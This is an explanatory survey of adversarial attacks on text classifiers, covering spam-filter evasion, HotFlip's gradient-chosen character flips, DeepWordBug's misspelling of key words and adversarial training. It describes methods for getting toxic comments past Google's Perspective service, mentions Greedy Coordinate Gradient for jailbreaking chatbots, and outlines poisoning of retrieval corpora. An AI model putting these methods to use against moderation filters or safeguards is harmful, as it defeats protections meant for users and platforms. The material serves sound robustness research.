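# Adversarial text attacks before large language models, from HotFlip and TextBugger to reading-comprehension distractors

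## What counts as an adversarial text, and where the idea came from

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a trained model get it wrong, without changing the answer people would judge correct. The name comes from image recognition. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that pixel changes too slight for the eye to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a quick way to compute such changes. From 2016 on, researchers tried the same thing on models that process text, such as classifiers of film reviews, question-answering systems and translators. They call the model under attack the victim model.

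Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give a short example in *TextAttack*. The classifier they attacked, which sorts film reviews into positive and negative, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. With "Spotless" in place of "Perfect", it rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

### Why text is not like an image

An attacker can darken a pixel very slightly but can't change a letter or a word by such a small amount, because there is no letter between two letters and no word halfway between "perfect" and "spotless". *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) adds that readers and spelling checkers can spot an edit to a text, and that a small edit can overturn the text's meaning. Deleting "not" from a review reverses its verdict, whereas changing a single pixel in a picture of a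 cat doesn't make it a picture of a different animal.

Text attackers therefore lack the image attackers' way of measuring the size of a change. An image attacker can cap the change to any pixel at some small number and be fairly sure that the picture still shows the same thing. A text attacker can count edits, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* that two replacements of equal size may produce a near-synonym in one case and an opposite in the other.

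*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes replacing invisibility with a set of constraints, from which an attacker picks those that fit the purpose. It illustrates them by breaking each one on a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. A version with "5umm3r's" and other garbling strays too far from the original spelling. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader will suspect that someone has altered the line. Not every attacker needs to meet all of these constraints. People who download a pirated document, for example, know that someone has altered it and don't care, as long as they can read it.

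The purpose of preserving meaning is usually validity, which requires that people still judge the original answer correct. But an edit can achieve one without the other. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct answer.

### Words as numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. A toy model that classifies reviews, with a vocabulary of three words, can represent each word as a one-hot vector, which has one position per vocabulary word and a single 1 marking the word that is present. This vector doesn't encode what the word means, so the model looks up the word's embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training to be useful for the task. Each embedding in this example has two numbers, and the figures are invented. The model adds the first number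 to half of the second to get a score s, then converts s into a probability p that the review is positive, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

| Word | One-hot vector | Embedding | Score s | Probability of "positive" | Loss if "positive" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| spotless | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| dreadful | (0, 0, 1) | (−2, −1) | −2.5 | 0.08 | 2.58 |

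The loss in the last column measures how wrong the model is. Here it equals −ln p, which is near zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability and grows as that probability shrinks. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each input number changes. For "perfect" it is about (−0.076, −0.038), so lowering either number raises the loss, and lowering the first raises it twice as fast.

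With an image, an attacker would follow the gradient a little way, say from (2, 1) to (1.9, 0.95). No word has that embedding, so an attacker changing text has to jump to one of the two other words. Both lie in the direction that raises the loss. "Dreadful" raises it more, but a review that calls a performance dreadful is negative, so the model would be right to label it negative, and only "spotless" yields an adversarial example.

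The models researchers actually attacked in this period were larger. A character-level convolutional network, or character CNN, slides small pattern detectors along the letters of a text and combines their outputs. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes words in order and updates a running state, with gates that control what it keeps and what it drops. BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes each word's representation from all the words around it. Google first trained it to fill in hidden words, and users then trained it further on their own tasks.

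### What the attacker can see, and how to keep score

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send texts to the model and see its output. A black-box attack is score-based if the output includes confidence values and label-only if it includes just the answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, explain that confidence values help guide a search because they shift a little with each useful edit. With only the answer, the attacker can't tell whether an edit has helped until the answer changes. An attacker who can't query the victim model freely may train a substitute and attack that instead, hoping that the resulting texts will also fool the victim, which is called transfer.

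The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a change that works. Attackers normally start from inputs that the victim model classified correctly. Accuracy after attack is the victim's accuracy with every successful change applied. If a model gets 90 of 100 reviews right and an attack flips 72 of those, the success rate is 80% and the accuracy after attack is 18%. Two other measures are the perturbation rate (the share of words or characters changed) and the number of queries the attack needs.

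Morris and colleagues ran several attacks on an LSTM sentiment classifier with 77.3% accuracy. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, reduced its accuracy to 23.5%, and TextFooler, which swaps in near-synonyms, reduced it to 2.2%. A word-swapping version of HotFlip, which has the advantage of using gradients, reduced it only to 64.6%. This doesn't show that gradients are useless, because the HotFlip version had a cap on how many words it could change and TextFooler had none.

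### The four parts of an attack

To make comparisons like this one manageable, Morris and colleagues split every attack into four parts. Their software toolkit, also named TextAttack, lets users change one part while keeping the others fixed. The "Perfect performance by the actor" example came from TextFooler, which divides into the four parts as follows.

- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. Here any label other than "positive" will do, which makes the attack untargeted. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer.
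- The transformation generates the allowed edits. TextFooler replaces a word with one of its neighbours in a space of embeddings that its makers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
- The constraints throw out bad candidates. The new word must lie close enough to the old one and be the same part of speech, and a separate model that turns whole sentences into vectors must place the two sentences near each other. "By" and "the" are off limits, since the toolkit's attacks leave such function words alone.
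- The search method decides what to try, and in which order. TextFooler removes each word in turn, notes how far the victim's confidence falls, and starts with the word whose removal hurts most.

Given a victim model F and an original text x, the attacker looks for a text x′ that satisfies the goal G(F, x′) and every constraint C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′). The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adopts this scheme and treats each attack as a constrained search.

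The search method matters because each replaceable word multiplies the number of possible texts. If "perfect", "performance" and "actor" each have fifty candidate replacements and can also be left alone, a five-word sentence containing them has 51³, or 132,651, versions. A greedy search that ranks the three words and then chooses a replacement for each in turn needs about 150 queries, but it may miss a successful combination whose replacements look unpromising individually. Some attackers therefore use genetic algorithms, which keep a population of altered texts and recombine the better ones, but need more queries.

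Splitting attacks up this way shows how much they share. In the toolkit's versions, DeepWordBug and TextBugger make the same four kinds of spelling edit and use the same greedy search. Their constraints differ, since DeepWordBug limits the number of character edits and TextBugger limits how far the sentence's vector may move. The split also corrected a result. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than an earlier genetic attack, but its lead came from looser rules about what counts as a synonym, not from a better search. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches identical constraints, the genetic one succeeded more often.

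### Too sensitive or too stable

The example of "perfect" and "spotless" shows a model changing its answer when the meaning has not changed. Jia and Liang call this oversensitivity. Image attacks exploit the same weakness, in which a model treats two pictures as different even though they look the same to a person.

Jia and Liang targeted the reverse error, which they call overstability. The sentences "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share most of their words but state different facts about different people. A model that matches words will take one for the other. Reliable paraphrase is hard to automate because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. An attacker who targets overstability can change the meaning on purpose, and only needs to make sure that the result doesn't contradict the correct answer. Jia and Liang added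 misleading sentences to passages and left the original sentences unchanged.

A model can have both weaknesses, and resisting one kind of attack is no evidence of resisting the other. For example, a classifier that ignored its input would be unaffected by synonym swaps, but it would also miss changes in meaning.

### Spam filters

People attacked text classifiers long before those classifiers were neural networks. Spammers padded their messages with innocent words and broke up telltale words with punctuation, and filter makers adapted. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a game in which each side has costs. Its filter was naive Bayes, a linear model that gives every word a fixed weight, the logarithm of P(word | spam)/P(word | legitimate). The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total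 exceeds a threshold. A spammer who knows the weights can add the words with the most negative weights, one by one, until the total drops below the threshold.

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer gained 20 units for each spam delivered and lost one for each word changed, so up to 20 changes were worth making. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, 408 got through. They also built a filter to counter such a spammer by working out which original messages could have been altered into the one received. It missed 93 under the first attack and 164 under the synonym attack.

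Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that the spammer knows the filter completely. The spammer in their study learns only whether a message gets through, so this is an early label-only attack. The algorithm starts from a message that passes, then undoes changes to the original spam, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the result still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that against a linear filter that records only which words are present, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. In their experiments, which used a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the median was 23 changed words against naive Bayes and 10 against a maximum entropy filter, another linear model. The attacks took a median of about 261,000 and 119,000 queries, respectively. These figures exclude the 16% and 28% of runs in which the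 algorithm never found a word to start from.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much querying a filter helps a spammer. Without queries, a spammer who chose words by comparing their frequencies in public text and public spam had to add 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, and 149 to get it past a maximum entropy filter. Querying reduced this to 29 words for naive Bayes, after about 62,000 queries, and 9 for maximum entropy, after about 69,000. The maximum entropy filter had missed 31% fewer spam messages on ordinary mail, but its higher accuracy did not protect it from the attack. In a preliminary test, retraining on attacked messages restored both filters.

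### The first attack on a recurrent network

A linear filter gives a word the same weight whatever its neighbours, but a word's influence in a neural network depends on the rest of the text, so there is no fixed list of good words for an attacker to find. The attacker can instead use the gradient to estimate which word changes would most affect the output for a particular text. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) did this in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, against an LSTM that classified film reviews.

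An LSTM feeds its state back into itself, which complicates ordinary differentiation. Papernot and colleagues unrolled this loop into a sequence with one step per word and computed the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its inputs. For a chosen word, the signs of these derivatives show whether to raise or lower each of the 128 numbers in its embedding to make the current label less likely. The researchers then searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding differed from the original in the directions closest to those signs, and substituted it. If the label did not change, they moved on to another word in the text.

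This worked on every one of the 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words, a perturbation rate of about 13%. That success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had reached 100% accuracy on those reviews but only 78.21% on reviews it had not seen, and Papernot and colleagues give no attack figure for the unseen ones. The attack also had no constraint on grammar or meaning. It turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A person would probably still read that as a garbled complaint, but Papernot and colleagues did not test human readers and left grammar to future work. Wang and colleagues later entered the example into a commercial sentiment service, whose rating also switched from negative to positive.

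### The order of the papers

Surveys disagree about who came first. Zhang and colleagues name Jia and Liang, while Wang and colleagues name Papernot and colleagues, and the dates support Wang and colleagues. The attacks did not develop in a single line. The reading-comprehension attack preceded the best-known misspelling attacks and used neither gradients nor misspellings. However, Daniel Lowd co-authored both the spam-filter papers and HotFlip.

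- 2004 and 2005: the attacks on linear spam filters.
- 2016: Papernot and colleagues attack an LSTM by means of its derivatives.
- July 2017: Jia and Liang add misleading sentences to reading-comprehension passages.
- December 2017: HotFlip uses gradients to choose which character to change.
- 2018: DeepWordBug misspells important words without access to gradients, and Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues publish the genetic attack with synonyms. TextBugger follows in December.
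- 2019: TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, and BERT is among its victims.
- 2020: attackers begin to use BERT itself to propose replacement words. The TextAttack toolkit appears, as does the study in which Morris and colleagues found that many altered texts had not kept their meaning.

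## HotFlip and the use of gradients to choose a character

In their attack on an LSTM, Papernot and colleagues used derivatives only to find a direction in which to look for a replacement word. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used them to score every possible single-character replacement directly. The model they attacked read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into categories. It put a story about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, in the World category with 57% confidence. When the attack changed "mood" to "mooP", the model put the story in Science/Technology with 95% confidence.

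### A flip as a vector

A character-level model receives each character as a one-hot vector with one entry per symbol in its alphabet. Replacing character a with character b, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, changes the entry for a from 1 to 0 and the entry for b from 0 to 1. Adding the flip to the original text x therefore means adding a vector v that has −1 in the entry for a, +1 in the entry for b, and 0 everywhere else in the text.

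No real text has a value between 0 and 1 in any of these entries, but the model's arithmetic works on such values all the same. The loss J therefore has a derivative with respect to every entry, including those for characters that are absent. Write ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ for the rate at which the loss rises as the entry for symbol b at position i grows. If the loss followed a straight line, the flip would change it by

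J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J · v = ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾.

All the other terms are zero because v is zero there. The attacker picks the position i and the new symbol b that make this difference largest. One forward pass (running the model on the text) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give all the derivatives, so scoring each flip takes one subtraction.

The same estimate can be written with embeddings. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* that looking up an embedding gives the same result as multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table, but only the multiplication has a derivative. HotFlip's score therefore equals the difference between the new and old embeddings, multiplied by the gradient at the old one. Papernot and colleagues had kept only the signs of that gradient, whereas HotFlip also uses its size.

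### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose a negative film review contains the word "bad" and the alphabet has only five symbols. The table shows invented derivatives of the loss for each symbol at each position in the word.

| Position and current character | a | b | d | k | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (b) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 (a) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 (d) | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

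The largest entry is 0.9, for "k" at position 2, but the "a" already there has 0.3, so that flip gains only 0.6. Changing the first letter to "d" gains 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0, more than any other flip. But it produces "dad", and Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a change only if the new word was not in the vocabulary, since turning one real word into another is more likely to change the meaning. The best remaining flip is "d" to "k" at position 3, which gives "bak" and an estimated gain of 0.4 − (−0.5) = 0.9, followed by "bax" with 0.7.

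Suppose the attacker runs the model on both words and finds that "bak" raises the loss by 0.2 and "bax" raises it by 1.1. HotFlip would have chosen "bak", the worse flip, because the gradient gives only the slope at the original text. A flip moves two entries by a full unit each, and the slope can change a lot along the way.

The gradient estimates for the toy classifier are much too low. Its gradient at "perfect" was (−0.076, −0.038), and replacing the word with "spotless" moves the embedding by (−3, 0), so the estimated rise in loss is 0.23. The loss actually rises by 0.89, from 0.08 to 0.97. For "dreadful" the estimate is 0.38 and the true rise is 2.50. The estimates are low because the classifier is so confident about "perfect" that its loss is almost flat at that point. They still rank the two words correctly, which is all an attacker needs to choose between them.

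*GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradients to search for tokens on which language models malfunction, notes that gradient estimates are most accurate close to the starting point and that HotFlip tests only one candidate per step. An attacker can reduce the resulting errors by using the gradient to shortlist candidates and then running the model on each one.

### Insertions, deletions and several changes at once

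HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of flips. It encodes each word in a fixed number of slots and fills the unused ones with padding. Inserting "T" into "you" to make "yoTu" replaces "u" with "T" in the third slot and padding with "u" in the fourth, so it counts as two flips. Deleting the "o" from "actor" moves the "r" one slot to the left and puts padding in its old slot, which is also two flips. HotFlip estimates the effect of the whole edit by adding the estimates for its flips.

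A long chain of flips could score higher simply because its estimate sums more terms, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the estimate by the length of the chain's vector. A chain of N flips is a vector with 2N entries of −1 or +1, so its length is √(2N). The flip from "bad" to "bak" then scores 0.9/√2, or about 0.64. An insertion made of two flips with an estimated total of 1.2 scores 1.2/√4 = 0.60, so it ranks lower despite its larger estimated effect. A reader sees one edit in either case. The penalty comes from the encoding and is largest for edits near the start of a long word, where many letters have to shift.

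One change is often not enough, so HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts in play. With a beam of 10, it keeps the ten best first changes, computes a new gradient for each of the ten resulting texts, extends each of them by another change, and again keeps the ten best. The score of a sequence is the sum of its estimates, each taken from the text as it stood when that change was made:

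score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃,

where x₁ is the text after the first change and x₂ the text after the second. Recomputing the gradient takes account of how earlier changes have altered the model's response to later ones.

HotFlip needs far fewer passes through the model than a search that tests every possible flip. With beam width b and a budget of r changes, it needs on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes. The exhaustive search needs on the order of brL|V| forward passes for a text of L characters and an alphabet of |V| symbols. For a beam of 10, a budget of 20 changes, 200 characters and 70 symbols, HotFlip needs about 200 passes of each kind, while the exhaustive search needs about 2.8 million forward passes.

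### The test on news stories

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a CharCNN-LSTM, which uses a character CNN to build a vector for each word and passes the vectors to an LSTM. The model classified stories from AG's News, which has 120,000 training stories and 7,600 test stories in four categories (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology). The attack used beam search with a beam width of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters in a story.

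HotFlip attacked a tenth of the test stories and counted an attack as successful only if the model's confidence in the wrong label met a chosen threshold. Even at a threshold of 0.9, beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the stories. At 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. About 80% of its edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one. Greedy search, which keeps only one altered text at each step, did worse, especially at high confidence thresholds.

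The attack also did much better than a black-box attack that queried the classifier with random character changes. That is a weak baseline, so the comparison doesn't show whether gradients would also beat a black-box attack that first works out which words matter.

To check whether the changes affected human readers, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave 600 stories to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with at least three people labelling each story. The classifier had labelled all 600 original stories correctly, but it mislabelled the 300 that the attack then altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered stories and 85.71% on the altered ones. They found the categories somewhat hard to tell apart even without alterations, and the altered letters made little difference.

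### Training on flipped text

Because HotFlip is fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could generate adversarial examples throughout training and add them to the training data. They compared this with two alternatives. One adds noise to the character embeddings, a method adapted from Takeru Miyato and colleagues, and the other trains on changes made by the black-box attacker. They then attacked the three resulting models and the baseline, using only character flips and counting any wrong label as a success, regardless of the model's confidence.

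| Training method | Error on unaltered stories | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Noise in the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Black-box character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip examples helped most and also improved accuracy on unaltered stories. Adding noise to the embeddings protected less well against real character changes, perhaps because the resulting inputs don't correspond to any actual text.

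Still, the attack beat the best of these models 69.32% of the time. The attacker used in training computed one gradient per story and immediately applied all the best flips from it, up to 20% of the characters. The attacker at test time used beam search and recomputed the gradient after each change, so it could find combinations that had not appeared in training, and flipping more characters in training did not make up for choosing them less carefully. Running the full search on every training story would have taken far more computation, and Ebrahimi and colleagues note that the strongest attacks in image recognition were also too slow to train on. They left insertions and deletions out of both training and testing because these take much longer to generate, so this figure does not measure resistance to them.

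### Why it found so few word swaps

The same formula works for words if the one-hot vectors represent words instead of characters. However, replacing a word can change the text's meaning and therefore its correct label, as "dreadful" did in the toy example, whereas a reader can usually recover a word with one wrong letter.

Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore accepted a replacement word only if it was the same part of speech as the original and the two words' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the vectors point the same way). They also ruled out replacing common function words and swapping one form of a word for another. Against a CNN that classified the sentiment of film reviews, one or two swaps produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly.

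The constraints rule out most of the substitutions the gradient ranks highest. In a review that the model rates negative, the words that would raise the loss most tend to have the opposite sentiment, so an attacker must not use them. Only a handful of close neighbours remain, and few of them change the model's prediction. Some of the successful substitutions are odd. One replaced "good" with "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", though the sentence is still a complaint about the film.

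Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such swaps threaten word-level models less. That conclusion holds under their constraints and limit of two swaps, but TextFooler, which had no such limit, later did far more damage.

### Why models that read letters are brittle

A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary and gives every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding. A character-level model computes a vector from the letters of any string, so a misspelling gets its own vector, which may lie so close to a different word's that the model treats it as that word. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that, in the model they attacked, the vector for "loral", made from "local", lay closest to those for "moral" and "coral". The nearest neighbours of "taln", made from "talk", included "tall" and "tale", and those of "owered", made from "lowered", included "powered". They argue that the character-level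 space is dense with strings of all kinds, so a small edit can move a word close to a different one.

This explanation is plausible but has little support. HotFlip shows only eight altered words, chosen because the original word was not among the five nearest neighbours of the altered one. It doesn't report how often that happens or how often it accounts for a wrong label.

More recent comparisons might seem to contradict it. *TokSuite* (2025) tested ByT5, a model that reads text byte by byte, and measured a relative performance drop of only 0.04 under English spelling errors. The model in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) builds words from bytes, and it withstood shuffled, random and deleted letters better than a model that reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the programming tests of *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a byte-level model solved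 fewer problems than a token-based one when the prompts were unaltered (26.2% against 32.9%) but more when they were altered (18.7% against 14.9%).

These studies applied preset kinds of noise, whereas HotFlip searches for the edits that do the most harm to a particular model. A model may cope well with random typing errors and still fail on the few that an attacker has picked for it. The studies also used token-based models, which split a misspelled word into different pieces instead of marking it as unknown, as older word-level models do.

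### Imitating HotFlip without gradients

HotFlip has to search from scratch for each new text, and it needs the target model's parameters. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, tried to remove both limits by training a second network to predict which flips HotFlip would make.

DistFlip is a network trained to imitate HotFlip. Its developers first trained their own classifier of toxic comments on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. They then ran HotFlip on each of 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier's probability for "toxic" fell below 0.15. Each flip became a training example, with the text before the flip as input and the position and new character as the correct output. During an attack, DistFlip needs no gradient from the victim and runs once per flip.

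| Attack on the toxicity classifier | Average flips needed | Time per attack, relative to DistFlip+ |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | not given |
| HotFlip, beam of 1 | 13.8 | 16.7 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 108 |
| DistFlip+ | 5.05 | 1 |

Gil and colleagues devised HotFlip+, a slower search than HotFlip, because the gradient's estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct". HotFlip+ uses the estimate to discard weak flips and then runs the classifier on the rest. With a beam of 3, it needed 3.2 flips, while HotFlip with a beam of 10 needed 4.5, which suggests that relying on the estimate alone adds flips. DistFlip+, the best of three versions, learned from HotFlip+. It needed slightly more flips than HotFlip with a beam of 5 or 10 but was 19 to 39 times as fast.

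A wide beam helps less than the averages suggest. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities and took many flips. On the other 85%, a beam of 1 needed an average of 2.24 flips and a beam of 10 needed 2.16.

Gil and colleagues then tested the attack on Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, whose model they couldn't inspect. They used DistFlip+ to alter 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer rated them toxic, then submitted the altered comments to Perspective. The average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67 after an average of five flips, and 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic". Some of these moved only to "uncertain", the label for scores between 0.3 and 0.7. The score of one comment, in which "sucks" had become "xuxks", fell from 0.93 to 0.22. In a separate check, annotators judged 89.8% of unaltered toxic comments toxic, and 87.6%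 of altered ones. The altered comments in that check came from a different version of DistFlip, so the figures don't directly confirm that people would still judge the 136 comments sent to Perspective toxic.

### Gradient-guided swaps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use HotFlip's estimate, though mostly to choose tokens rather than characters. Most current language models take tokens as input, so changing one letter can change how the text is divided, and there is no one-hot vector for the letter with which to compute a gradient. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, note that HotFlip's gradients for characters work only on character-level models. Their own attack, Charmer, goes back to querying the model. It puts a space at each position in turn to find the 20 where the loss responds most, then tries every character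 at those positions. On AG's News it fooled BERT in 98.51% of attacks with 3.68 character edits on average, so a model that takes tokens as input is no safer from character edits.

The same estimate works for tokens. After HotFlip, researchers used it to attack translation systems and to build phrases that cause errors on many inputs. The best-known later method based on it is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding prompts that make chatbots produce harmful answers, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the gradient to list promising tokens for each position, runs the model on a random batch of single swaps from those lists, and keeps the best swap.

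Work from 2026 uses the estimate for various purposes, several of them not attacks. Cardoso and colleagues search for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to learn what the feature responds to. They describe the gradient's ability to predict the effect of a swap as an assumption, and use it to choose only half of their swaps, drawing the rest from the model's own predictions. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) uses gradients to make test sentences harder to translate while keeping them fluent. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tries HotFlip as a defence, choosing swaps that would most harm a second model trained on the first one's output without permission. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring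 Models*, use such swaps to attack models and to train them.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared gradient-guided swaps with random ones at the same positions in four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. For each position, they used the gradient to shortlist the 50 tokens with the highest estimated damage, ran the model on each, and kept the most damaging one. These swaps disrupted the output of all six models more than random swaps did. But the researchers didn't test the random tokens before using them, so part of the advantage may come from trying 50 candidates rather than from using the gradient to choose them.

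The attack's main practical limit is still its dependence on one model. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, used it against search systems that represent queries and passages as vectors and return the passages closest to the query. The attacker writes a 50-token passage of gibberish, improves it by repeatedly swapping tokens, and plants it in the collection so that it turns up in many searches. Li and colleagues cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes by targeting the average of a batch of queries instead of each query separately. With ten planted passages among 2.7 million, at least one appeared in the top 20 results for 96.9% of test queries on a retriever called Contriever, but for only 2.9% on another, DPR. Passages made for one retriever had a 0% success rate on a different one in most cases.

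## DeepWordBug, TextBugger and the misspelling of important words

HotFlip needs a model's gradients, which companies don't reveal for the services they sell. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* that an attacker can do without them. They used the public demonstration page of Google's Perspective service, where anyone could type in a phrase and see its toxicity score. They took nine of the page's sample phrases, which scored between 79% and 91%, and misspelled the insulting words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, putting a dot inside the word or spacing its letters out. The scores fell to between 2% and 20%.

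They found these edits by trial and error. Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings, so an attacker might have to try several. But an edit that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so the attacker could build a dictionary of successful edits. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that the service had not improved significantly since, although the paper mainly covers insults negated with "not".

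DeepWordBug and TextBugger, both from 2018, automate the process. They estimate which words a classifier relies on most and misspell those.

### Why a misspelled word disappears

A word-level model treats a misspelled word as "unknown". Suppose the toy film-review classifier, whose vocabulary contains only "perfect", "spotless" and "dreadful", uses the embedding (0, 0) for every other word. "Perfcet" gets a score of 0, so the probability of "positive" is 0.50 instead of 0.92. For "dreadfull", it is 0.50 instead of 0.08. A person still reads both words as the writer intended, but the misspelling removes the model's only evidence. In a longer review, the remaining words would decide the label.

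Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. They argue that a random edit will rarely turn one real word into another, because there are about eight billion possible seven-letter strings and a model's dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. The argument is weaker for short words, since there are only 17,576 three-letter strings and many of those one letter away from "bad" are words. They also cite psychological research in which swapped letters slowed human reading by only about 11%.

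If rare and misspelled words appear more often in one class of training texts, the model learns to associate the unknown embedding with that class. In the Enron collection of emails, 70% of the unknown words occurred in spam. Misspelling a word therefore made an email look more like spam, so the attack worked better on legitimate emails than on spam, the opposite of what a spammer would want.

### How DeepWordBug ranks words

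DeepWordBug can't compute a gradient, so it shows the model different parts of the text and compares the confidence values. Let F be the model's confidence in the label it gave the original text. Gao and colleagues tried four scores for the word xᵢ in a text of n words:

- The replace-1 score is the fall in F when "unknown" takes the place of xᵢ and the rest of the text stays the same.
- The temporal head score is F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the change when the model reads one word further from the beginning.
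- The temporal tail score is F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ), the difference the word makes to the text that follows it.
- The combined score is the head score plus λ times the tail score, where λ is a weight that the attacker sets.

The head score can be low for a word that matters only because of what comes after it. Suppose a classifier's confidence in "negative" for the review "Hardly funny" is 0.90, and that it is 0.50 for an empty text, 0.55 for "hardly" alone and 0.15 for "funny" alone (all invented values). "Hardly" has a head score of 0.05 but a tail score of 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. "Funny" has a head score of 0.35 and a tail score of −0.35. With λ = 1, the combined score is 0.80 for "hardly" and 0 for "funny", so the attack misspells "hardly" first.

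DeepWordBug then works down the ranking and makes a random edit in each word. It can swap two adjacent letters ("Artsit" for "Artist"), substitute a letter ("Arxist"), delete one ("Artst") or insert one ("Articst"). It stops when the edit distance from the original text reaches a set limit. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two texts, so a swap adds two and the other edits add one. The kind of edit makes little difference against a word-level model because every misspelling becomes the same "unknown". Swaps did worse only because the limit allowed half as many of them.

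### What DeepWordBug did to two classifiers

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets, including news stories, product reviews and spam. They attacked two models, an LSTM that read words in both directions and a character CNN, with a budget of 30 units per text. The table gives the average fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy. On Amazon reviews, for example, the attack using the tail score lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 42.6%, which counts as a 55% fall.

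| How the attack chose words or characters | Word-level LSTM | Character CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Size of the gradient | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Replace-1 score | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Temporal head score | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Temporal tail score | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined score | 64.4% | 30.4% |

Which word the attack changed mattered far more than how it misspelled the word. The character CNN has no "unknown" token for misspelled words, but it still lost almost half its accuracy when the attack used the replace-1 score to choose which characters to change.

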